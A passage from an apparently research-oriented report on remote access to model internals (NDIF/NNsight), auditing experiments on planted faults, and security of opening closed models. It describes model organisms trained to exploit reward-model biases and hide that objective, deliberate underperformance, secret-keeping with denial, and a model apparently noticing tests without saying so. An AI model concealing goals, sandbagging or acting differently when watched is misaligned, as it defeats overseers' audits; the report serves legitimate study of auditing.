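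- A getter carries a value from the model to an operation in the experiment, so the set of getters is G ⊆ V × A′.
- A setter carries a value from the experiment back to an operation in the model, so the set of setters is S ⊆ V′ × A.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle. For a getter (v, a′) and a setter (w′, b), no path may lead from b to v or from w′ to a′. An experiment can therefore use a value read from layer 5 to change layer 10, but not the reverse in the same pass, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. For the reverse, a researcher can run the model twice and carry the value from the first run into the second. The rule makes sense only if it applies to each edit separately, because applying it to a whole experiment would forbid changing a layer and then reading the model's answer, as most such experiments do.

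The experiment that made Llama-3.1-8B write "lie" instead of "truth" works this way. Each layer of that model has 14,336 neurons, whose values pass through a matrix before they affect the next layer. The experiment changes neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16:

- A getter takes the neurons' values at the last token of "The truth is the".
- An operation replaces the three chosen values with 10.
- A setter passes the altered values back to the matrix, and the model continues through its remaining layers.
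- Another getter takes the model's scores for the next token, and `.save()` marks them for return.

The researcher's computer then picks the token with the highest score, which is "lie". The server doesn't keep the change, so the next user gets the original model.

A second example uses activation patching, which tests what an activation does by copying it from one prompt into another. The researcher gives the model two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The researcher then copies the layer-5 activation at the end of "Colosseum" into the matching place in the Louvre prompt, and the model's answer to that prompt changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The copied activation must therefore carry enough information about the landmark to determine the city.

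NNsight has changed since the paper. According to its current guide, an experiment runs as ordinary code in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value that the model hasn't computed yet. The experiment must access layers in the order the model computes them, or it fails. Since version 0.5.16, released in January 2026, NNsight (2026) has sent the researcher's source code to the server, so the researcher's computer and the server no longer need the same version of Python.

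### The survey behind the project

To find out which models researchers study, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. They removed surveys, tutorials, papers from before 2019 and papers without experiments on open-weight models of the usual design. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on the MMLU test. In this sample, 60.6% of recent papers used low-scoring models. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

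They attribute part of this gap to the cost and difficulty of running large models. That is plausible, but researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to analyse completely, or reuse a model from earlier papers to make results easier to compare. The survey can't separate these reasons from cost. It also covers only papers from the reference list of a single review.

### Speed

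Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples from a standard test set. On a machine with four H100 chips, NNsight without NDIF was about as fast as three existing libraries, taking 0.34 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B compared with 0.33 to 0.35 for the others. They then compared local runs with runs through an NDIF server, using Llama models and OPT, an older family of open-weight models from Meta.

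| Model | Local: loading | Local: patching | NDIF: setup | NDIF: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 s | 0.02 s | 0.15 s | 0.54 s |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 s | 0.26 s | 0.32 s | 0.55 s |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 s | 1.89 s | 0.42 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 s | 0.33 s | 0.52 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 s | 1.99 s | 0.70 s | 2.37 s |

Patching through NDIF was slower for every model. NDIF saves time only because the model is already in memory, and that advantage shrinks as an experiment gets longer. For OPT-66B, the two methods take equally long when the number of batches n satisfies

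23.70 + 1.89n = 0.42 + 2.74n

which gives n ≈ 27. For Llama-3.1-70B, n is about 114. Patching each of OPT-66B's 64 layers in turn would take 64 batches, so a team that already owned a suitable machine would finish sooner by using it. The stronger argument for NDIF is that most teams don't own one.

The service also slows down as more people use it. In a simulation with up to 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B on one chip, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled one request at a time. Response times also became less predictable. The team planned to let several users share a single run of the model.

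The closest public alternative to NDIF was Petals, in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers and pass activations to one another. Petals can't run a researcher's edits on those computers, so researchers have to download an activation, edit it on their own machine and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed both systems on a server with one RTX A6000 chip and connected to it at about 60 MB per second. The systems were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it made the edits and calculated the result on the server.

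Anthropic built a tool called Garçon that gives its staff remote access to the internals of large models. Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code, which makes it unsafe for several people to share one copy of a model, so each user needs their own. NDIF's original design let users share a copy because an intervention graph can be checked and combined with others before it runs. NNsight now sends source code instead, so NDIF has to rely more on other safeguards to isolate users from one another.

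### How much data to bring back

Activations take up far more space than text. Suppose a researcher wants one activation vector per token from every layer of Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers. For 1,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the download is

1,000 × 126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB

At 60 MB per second, that takes about 69 seconds. If the researcher needs only a single score, such as how much a patch raised the probability of "Rome", the server can calculate it and return a few bytes.

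Whether researchers download activations or process them on the server matters more in larger studies. For example, researchers may train a probe, a small classifier, on activations to find out what information they contain. For 10 million tokens, the activations from one layer of this model would fill 328 GB and take about an hour and a half to download. Downloading them from all 126 layers would take eight days. Training the probe on the server avoids the download.

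The same arithmetic shows why Petals was slow at patching. With a model this wide and 1,000 tokens, editing one layer's activations on the user's own computer would mean moving 33 MB each way, which takes more than a second in total at 60 MB per second.

If a service returns only a score, the work is harder to check later. To try a different measure proposed by a critic, the team has to rerun the experiment, and the service may have changed or closed by then. When the activations behind a paper's main result fill only a few gigabytes, the team can store them cheaply, and other researchers can reanalyse them without the model. Testing a new intervention still requires running the model.

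### NDIF in 2026

In the first half of 2026, NDIF was free and ran on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four A40 chips each, or 32 chips in total. It labels Llama-3.1-8B and 70B "hot", and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1 "warm".

"Warm" probably means that the server loads the model when someone requests it. The eight H200 chips have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, so they can't hold both Llama-3.1-405B (about 810 GB at 16-bit precision) and DeepSeek-R1 (about 670 GB even at 8-bit) at once. If the server does load models on request, researchers who want the largest ones may have to wait, and would then lose the main advantage that NDIF had in the speed tests.

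NDIF also offers gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, and lets users request other models, including checkpoints. Access to checkpoints could help answer a question like Schreiber and Goldstein's about when in training a behaviour appears, if the developer has published them.

The rules on who may use the service are unclear. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, but its *Get Started* page describes all the models as open for public use and invites readers to register for a free key. A researcher outside the US would be wise to ask before planning a study around NDIF. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF's introductory pages don't mention any limit on each user's requests or how long each model will stay available.

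The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the project, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. That announcement named DeltaAI, a newer machine at the same centre, as the planned host, and the 2024 paper credits DeltaAI with providing most of the computing. NDIF's later pages name Delta, so the service seems to have changed hardware. NDIF lists a small staff of three software engineers, an outreach manager and five professors.

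NDIF's home page mentions more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, while its citation page lists 32 under "Research Using NDIF". Much of the gap may come from papers that used NNsight on local machines, which makes 32 the better estimate for the remote service. Neither figure shows whether anyone has used NDIF to repeat another team's experiment.

### A European copy

Because NDIF's server code is public, other institutions can set up the same service. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 as part of a master's programme. The team followed NDIF's installation guide and used one server with eight RTX A6000 chips. They chose 16 researchers from seven European countries out of 29 applicants.

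The pilot offered GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Users mostly chose GPT-2 and the 8-billion model, and used the 70-billion model only occasionally, even though access to it was free. This suggests that lack of access isn't the only reason researchers study small models, but the trial lasted just six weeks, and models spread across several chips sometimes crashed.

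Requests rose to more than 700 a day in the final week, and most succeeded. Some models froze or stopped partway through an experiment, and downloading activations sometimes took 30 minutes. At the Petals test's speed of 60 MB per second, a user could download 108 GB in that time, so either some users saved very large amounts of data or the connection was much slower. Heithoff and colleagues mention limited bandwidth, and users asked for compressed results and automatic retries.

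The software also wasted memory because two models couldn't share a chip. For example, GPT-2 small needs about half a gigabyte but occupied a whole 48 GB chip.

Users rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, and all who answered wanted to keep their access. About half estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. Those shares are consistent with six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback. The feedback is therefore weak evidence of the service's value, but the technical results don't depend on it.

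The most useful result for independence is that a small university could run its own copy of the service. It could not have taken over all of NDIF's work, because the Ansbach server had 384 GB of graphics memory, less than half of what Llama-3.1-405B needs at 16-bit precision.

The team also tried a cluster at another German university, with eight AMD chips and 1,536 GB of memory in total. Most of the code worked after small changes, but the cluster didn't allow Docker, the container software that NDIF relies on, and it allocated computing time in fixed sessions. Fixed sessions are poorly suited to a service that has to answer requests at any hour, though one session may be enough for a team that wants to repeat a single experiment.

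### Training a model on someone else's computers

Some studies need to change a model's weights, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o. NDIF gives users copies of the weights to work with so that nobody can alter the shared model. A researcher can still train a small addition called a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to the output of one or more layers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code that trains one on Llama-3.1-70B. The server creates and trains the adapter, then sends it to the researcher.

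An adapter is much smaller than the model. The one in the example multiplies a list of 8,192 numbers by a matrix that reduces it to four, then by another that expands it again. It therefore has

2 × 8,192 × 4 = 65,536

trained numbers, which take up about 130 KB at two bytes each. The model itself takes up about 140 GB. If the team publishes the adapter with its paper, anyone with a copy of Llama-3.1-70B can recreate the altered model, even if NDIF has closed.

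OpenAI's fine-tuning service works differently. Customers don't get the altered weights, so they lose their versions when OpenAI retires the original model.

This sample code shows what NNsight can express, but the paper reports no experiment with it. Similar code, which trains a probe on Llama-3.1-405B, sets the activation width to 4,096 instead of 16,384, so it would fail as printed. NDIF also can't replace researchers' own machines for studies that retrain all of a large model's weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the gradients take as much memory as the model itself at the same precision, and common training methods store more numbers for every weight.

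Companies also offer hosted training for open-weight models. Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* advertises one such service, Together Post-Training. For a study that others may want to repeat, the most important term of such a service is whether customers can download the trained weights. If they can't, they are in much the same position as OpenAI's customers, even though the original model is public. With the weights, the dataset and the training settings, a second team can test the result on another host. Access to intermediate checkpoints also matters.

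### NDIF and the four requirements

NDIF is strongest on access to internals. Researchers can read activations and gradients, change them, and train probes and adapters. The remaining limits are practical ones, such as bandwidth, waiting times and the choice of models.

Anyone can check which public weights an experiment was meant to use, but NDIF, like any host, can change the hardware and software that run them. The experiment's code can also go out of date. In the 2024 paper's examples, researchers request gradients before telling the model to calculate them. Current versions of NNsight require these requests to be inside a special block of code, in reverse order of the layers, so the examples need rewriting. A team can install the old version of the library on its own machine, but using it with NDIF also requires the server to accept requests from that version.

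Models can also disappear quickly from other academic hosts. In March 2026, a hardware failure at CERIT-SC, a Czech computing centre, took its Kimi model offline, and the centre had no other machine large enough to run it. On 20 April, the centre replaced Kimi K2.5 with Kimi K2.6. Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview* describes a US academic service that offered four recent open-weight models in October 2026, through a chat page and an ordinary API. Together AI keeps retuning its software as models, traffic and chips change, which may suit most customers but makes an exact rerun harder.

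NDIF still supports Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, and this helps anyone repeating older work. Users also want new models (those in the European pilot asked for Qwen and Gemma 3), but a small service can't keep every model loaded.

A researcher who relies on NDIF depends on a grant, a supercomputing centre and a small team. The model's developer also has some control, because NNsight fetches the model's outline from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and some restrict who can download them. If Meta refuses someone access to a Llama model there, that person can't use it through NDIF either. NDIF's independence therefore depends on copies of the weights held elsewhere, which a team could study with NNsight on rented machines if the service closed.

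NDIF asks users to cite its paper and to send an email when they publish. There is no request for advance approval on its citation page. When a model's weights are public, a host has little to protect by reviewing results, and a team that objected to a new rule could move its work elsewhere.

### Extending the design to closed models

These services don't give researchers access to the internals of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call a key limitation. They argue that companies could adopt the design while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. The engineering tests support part of that argument, because researchers ran useful experiments without holding the weights. But the tests don't show that the design would protect secret weights from theft, because NDIF's models are already public.

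Anthropic had built such a tool, Garçon, for its own staff by 2021, which suggests that building one isn't the main obstacle for a developer. Opening it to outsiders raises questions of security and control that a company faces less with its employees.

Bau, who directs NDIF, imagines several providers using the same interface, including neutral hosts that don't compete with the developers or their customers. A neutral host could protect a customer's training data from a developer that might become a rival. It could also give researchers some independence, if its agreement with the developer guaranteed access for a fixed period. But if that agreement ended, researchers would have no public copy of the model to use.

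Bau suggests that providers could update models automatically when someone discovers a new risk, which he counts as an advantage of the shared service. These updates would make replication harder. To repeat earlier work on a closed model, researchers would need the provider to keep the old version running for them after moving everyone else to the new one.

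## Experiments that give auditors different levels of access

Giving outsiders access to a closed model's internals would cost the developer money and carry some risk, so it matters how much more they would find with that access. The best evidence comes from audits in which people or AI agents look for a fault planted in a model. Because the experimenters know what the fault is, they can count how often auditors find it with different kinds of access.

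### The argument for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the hypothesis that these experiments test. They argue that queries can reveal faults but can't rule them out. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently once users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect more examples of answers that look even-handed. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way, although the classifier may be too weak.

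Casper and colleagues also expected that gradients would speed up the search for harmful inputs and that fine-tuning would bring out abilities a developer had suppressed. They classed access to training data, code and internal test results separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Their paper surveys earlier research and reports no new experiments.

The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure they like on a model through an interface but can't copy its weights. In its table of techniques, this allows everything that full white-box access does except copying. If the table is right, auditors can discover as much remotely as they could with a copy of the weights. NDIF offers something close to this access for open-weight models.

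*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system actually behaves. It also examines when auditors need more access.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The training had three stages:

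1. The model learned from invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for answers that recommend films.
2. Further training on sample answers, and then on rewards, taught it to act on those biases.
3. Training against probing questions taught it to conceal the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (tools that break activations down into features people can label), manipulative prompts and searches of the training data.

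This result is weaker evidence for releasing weights than it looks. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the query-only team. The three successful teams also had both weights and data, so we can't tell from their success which of the two mattered.

Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) helps a little with the second problem. Anthropic had AI agents play the same game, which they can repeat from the same starting point any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. A developer could offer the search tool without releasing the weights. But Anthropic warns that it also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates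 may not carry over to other audits.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the sparse autoencoder in the original audit was trained on the invented documents. A success that seemed to come from access to the model's internals therefore depended partly on those documents.

The researchers rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using the original documents but a simpler method for the later training. Two prompting tricks that had drawn information about the biases out of the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the rebuilt one. A standard sparse autoencoder, which had not been trained on the documents, contained a feature that became active where the model exploited a bias. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they can't tell whether the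 feature would have helped a blind team.

The UK AI Security Institute tested how auditors performed as their access increased. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave one team five altered models and asked which ones deliberately underperformed on tests. The team first spent 160 person-hours working with prompts, transcripts and activations, but without gradients or training. It classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not deliberately underperforming. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. The improvement could be due to luck or to having already studied the same models. Training was still the team's most effective way of detecting underperformance, and hosted fine-tuning can provide it.

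### Comparisons across many models

To get past such small numbers, researchers have built sets of altered models and had AI auditors examine them. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods did not need access to the model's internals. One was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Such methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but almost every method failed on the secret word. Tools that read activations generally beat a simple baseline but were less effective than prefilling.

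A newer tool, the activation oracle, did better on secret-keeping tasks. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that the oracle matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

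| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The black-box tools did better than chat alone only when the helper model supplied many varied prompts. Tools that used internals helped on the easiest group of models, where they averaged 46.9% against 40.2% for chat. On models with the stronger training against confession, they averaged more than three points below chat. Honesty steering hurt results because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

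Some large effects in AuditBench don't show up in the averages. In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It found the bias in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper. The agent never found another behaviour, uncritical praise for Anthropic's researchers, with tools that used internals, but on one model it found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's next message.

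The winning tools are "black-box" only in a loose sense. The auditor never sees an activation but needs an interface that accepts a half-written answer or raw text outside the chat format. Cywiński and colleagues also count writing part of the user's turn as non-standard access. A developer could therefore make outside audits considerably stronger just by adding these options to its API.

### When queries already contain the answer

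In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when access to a model's internals gives an auditor information beyond the model's text output. They trained 720 small models, each with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car by checking up to four of ten listed attributes. Some models learned to give a true explanation of their rule, some a false one and some none. The auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information about the same ten cases, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

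| What the auditor had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching, which uses gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Ten decisions and a program that knows the type of rule | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

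Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradients added about four points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable gain.

In the last row of the table, a simple program with no access to internals came close to the best gradient method when explanations were false, because it searched for a type of rule known in advance. Knowing what kind of fault to expect can help an auditor about as much as access to the model's internals.

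Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internals can add. Let D be the ten decisions, V the explanation, W the output of an internal tool, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible auditor with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much the tool's output says about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If I is zero, internals can't help. If it is 0.02 (in natural units of information), they can add at most √0.01 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. Real auditors can fall below the lower limit because extra information can mislead them, as honesty steering did in AuditBench.

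The number of queries matters too. Relevance patching led by about ten points when explanations were false or missing and the auditor saw three decisions instead of ten. The lead shrank as the auditor saw more decisions. So part of the benefit of gradients is that the auditor needs fewer queries, which matters little to someone who can easily send thousands.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers can accidentally make a planted behaviour easy or hard to find. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues got unrealistically good results from internal tools on the secret-word models because they had trained those models on too narrow a set of examples. Adding unrelated conversations to the training data removed the advantage.

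In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of tools that examine model internals still varied greatly with the training method. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into a model's normal training, often produced the models that were hardest for these tools to read.

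Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that whether internal tools help also depends on the behaviour being audited. They audited 163 medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age. All three internal tools they tried improved audits of race bias, but one made audits of age bias worse. Querying alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, which agrees with the result from *Pando*.

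*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that current internal tools such as activation oracles give auditing agents no clear gains. Output comparisons also work well for finding differences between two models, which a team needs to do when it suspects that a host has changed something. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model comparing outputs did about as well as a sparse autoencoder.

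These results are evidence against the idea that today's internal tools usually find more faults. They hardly affect Casper and colleagues' best argument, which was about ruling faults out, because most of these benchmarks reward an auditor for naming a fault that is certainly there. Taylor and colleagues included models without faults, and false positives were a large part of the problem. Research on mechanisms requires access to activations regardless of how these tools perform in audits.

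### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares auditors who hold the weights with auditors who have equally deep access to the same model on someone else's computers, and none uses a second team to confirm the first team's findings. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) comes closer than most to isolating the effect of weights, because it gives one AI auditor the same calculation tool with and without them. But the auditor gets the weights only for two networks with no planted flaw, so the comparison can't show whether weights help an auditor find planted flaws.

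An experiment that filled the gap could run like this:

1. An independent host makes several hundred altered copies of an open-weight model, using varied behaviours and training methods, along with copies that have only harmless changes. It doesn't publish the altered weights.
2. The host assigns auditors at random to queries, remote internals or a local copy. The query group gets prefilling, raw text and output probabilities. The remote group can also read and change activations, compute gradients and train adapters.
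3. Half of each group can search the training data, which separates the two advantages that Marks and colleagues' successful teams shared.
4. Everyone gets the same time, computing budget and software, such as NNsight.
5. Judges who don't know what access an auditor had count the correct findings, missed faults and false alarms.
6. Six months later, new auditors receive the reports and code, with the same kind of access as the original auditors. They rerun each analysis and then test its claim with an experiment of their own. In the meantime the host has updated its software and replaced hardware as it normally would.

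The gap between the query and remote groups would measure the value of internals, and the gap between the remote and local groups would measure the value of holding the weights. A small remote–local gap would be the interesting result, but failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. The experimenters would have to say beforehand how much worse remote access could be and still count as a replacement. Suppose they choose ten percentage points, both groups really succeed half the time, and the experimenters accept a 5% risk of wrongly passing remote access and want an 80% chance of passing it if it deserves to. Each group then needs

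n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 309

audits, each of a different model. That is far too many for human teams, so AI agents would have to do most of the work, with a few human teams as a check on whether the agents' results apply to people.

The sixth step would need a separate count, because only claims that survive the first round are worth repeating. The remote group is also most likely to fall behind at this step, because only the local group can freeze its software.

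## Whether developers could safely open the internals of closed models

NDIF's models are already public. A similar service for a closed model would have to let researchers measure what happens inside the model while preventing them, and anyone who broke into their accounts, from obtaining a copy.

### What detailed outputs reveal

A model's outputs depend on its weights and so reveal some information about them. Text reveals very little, since one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits. One activation vector from Llama-3.1-405B holds 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 262,000 bits. Much of that information concerns the prompt, but collecting many such vectors still reveals far more about the model than collecting text. Gradients can reveal even more, since a full set of weight gradients contains one number for every weight.

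Charnock and colleagues warn that even log-probabilities can reveal design details such as the width of a model's layers, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. They cite Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a commercial API had leaked part of its underlying model. OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs to make this harder.

Researchers want many precise numbers from a model's internals, and someone trying to steal the model would want them too. The developer can round the numbers or return fewer of them, but that makes small effects harder to measure.

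The service also gives attackers new ways to reach the model. Someone who steals a researcher's password gets whatever access the researcher had. Researchers' code runs on machines that hold the weights, and a flaw in the barrier between the code and the weights could let the code read them directly. That risk is greater when the service accepts ordinary source code, as NDIF now does.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and borrowing safeguards from other industries. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

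### The RUSI study

In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published a study of these risks, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The study drew on 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. The researchers held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and also consulted experts individually. Google supported the project. The study covers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers.

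Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks and rate them for different kinds of access. The table shows the three kinds that matter most for a remote-internals service. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of how it was made | Low | Medium | – |
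| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should have ended | Medium | – | High |

The ratings are expert judgements that the study calls indicative, and it describes some of the threats as hypothetical. The categories are also too broad to settle how risky an NDIF-like service would be. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and its high rating for theft reflects the risk of someone copying the weights directly. A service that returned only activations wouldn't allow that. "Changing internals" covers both permanent changes to the weights and changes to activations. The study defines tampering as a lasting change that affects later users, whereas NDIF discards each researcher's edits after the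 request.

One of the study's examples is a good argument for giving researchers remote access instead of copies of the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but the full model still appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A careless or dishonest user of a remote service would have no copy to post.

RUSI recommends technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. Developers would use sealed hardware, block exports, limit each connection to a defined task and make credentials expire automatically. They would also log sessions, review patterns of queries and screen evaluators' staff. Contracts would require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data. RUSI also recommends that security concerns should not delay safety-critical evaluations.

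Some of these safeguards would make studies harder to repeat. If the first team has to destroy its activations, nobody can reanalyse them. If its access covers one task and then expires, a second team has to negotiate a new agreement before it can start.

### Designs that limit what researchers can take

A developer could keep the raw activations on its servers and return only measurements computed from them, a restricted form of the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. For example, a researcher could train a probe on the server and receive only its accuracy. The probe itself might have to stay on the server, because a simple probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector and would reveal the width of the layer.

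This rules out research that begins by looking through raw activations for something unexpected, and makes reanalysis harder. The developer would still have to restrict the measurements, since a user could otherwise define one that returned an activation.

This design is probably the easiest to open to a second, unaffiliated team. If the team reruns published code on the same model and gets the published numbers, the developer reveals nothing new. A developer could therefore store approved experiments and let any registered researcher rerun them at little extra risk. A replication that uses a new experiment would need another review.

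*Query limits* allow raw activations but restrict their quantity. Suppose a model is as wide as Llama-3.1-405B and its developer allows each project 1 GB of activations. One token's activations from one layer take up 32,768 bytes, so the allowance covers

1,000,000,000 / 32,768 ≈ 30,500 tokens

That is enough for detailed work on a few hundred short prompts. Training a probe on 10 million downloaded activations would take 328 times as much, and training a sparse autoencoder usually takes even more. A second team could have its own limit, but a developer worried about teams pooling their data might make all teams share one limit, and the first study could then use up the allowance a replication needs.

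Vetting limits who gets access without making any analysis technically impossible, though a developer could reject applicants because of what they plan to study. OpenAI already vets security researchers through Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives those it approves more permissive versions of its models. An unaffiliated team could use a vetted service only if it passed the same checks. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing evaluators' security before they get access. A specialist company would pass such an assessment more easily than a small university group. If the developer made the decisions, it could also exclude its critics. An independent body with published criteria would be fairer to unaffiliated teams.

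In a supervised facility, researchers work on the developer's premises, using its equipment. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could even examine weights in a secure room. This allows the widest range of experiments on the model, because researchers can look at raw data without taking it away. But they can't do work that requires taking data out, such as comparing the activations with those of another company's closed model, and they can't follow up an idea after their visit ends. A second team would need an invitation, travel money and someone at the company to supervise it, so this design suits unaffiliated researchers least.

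Secure computation aims to hide the weights from the researcher and the test from the developer, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes confidential inference, in which the company hosting the computation sees neither the user's input nor the weights. The sealed chip areas described earlier are one way to do this.

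But a developer that can't see a test also can't check whether its results would reveal too much about the weights. The two sides would have to agree on a rule beforehand, such as one score per test, and build it into the sealed program. That rules out exploratory work, in which researchers use each result to choose the next question. Charnock and colleagues add that these sealed areas, called secure enclaves, require everyone involved to be online at once. They also say that such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably at scale.

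Physical attacks are a weak point here too. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they can expose the weights in a graphics chip's memory, so a developer would prefer to keep the machines in its own building. The researcher would then have to trust the developer not to use a similar attack to read the test.

A second team could use such a system if the developer gave it access and kept the model available. The first team could pass on its sealed test, and the proofs of model identity described earlier could show that both teams had used the same weights.

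### The argument for equal access

Some findings about closed models already depend on access that only staff have. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One language model translates an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Using the tool, the researchers found cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

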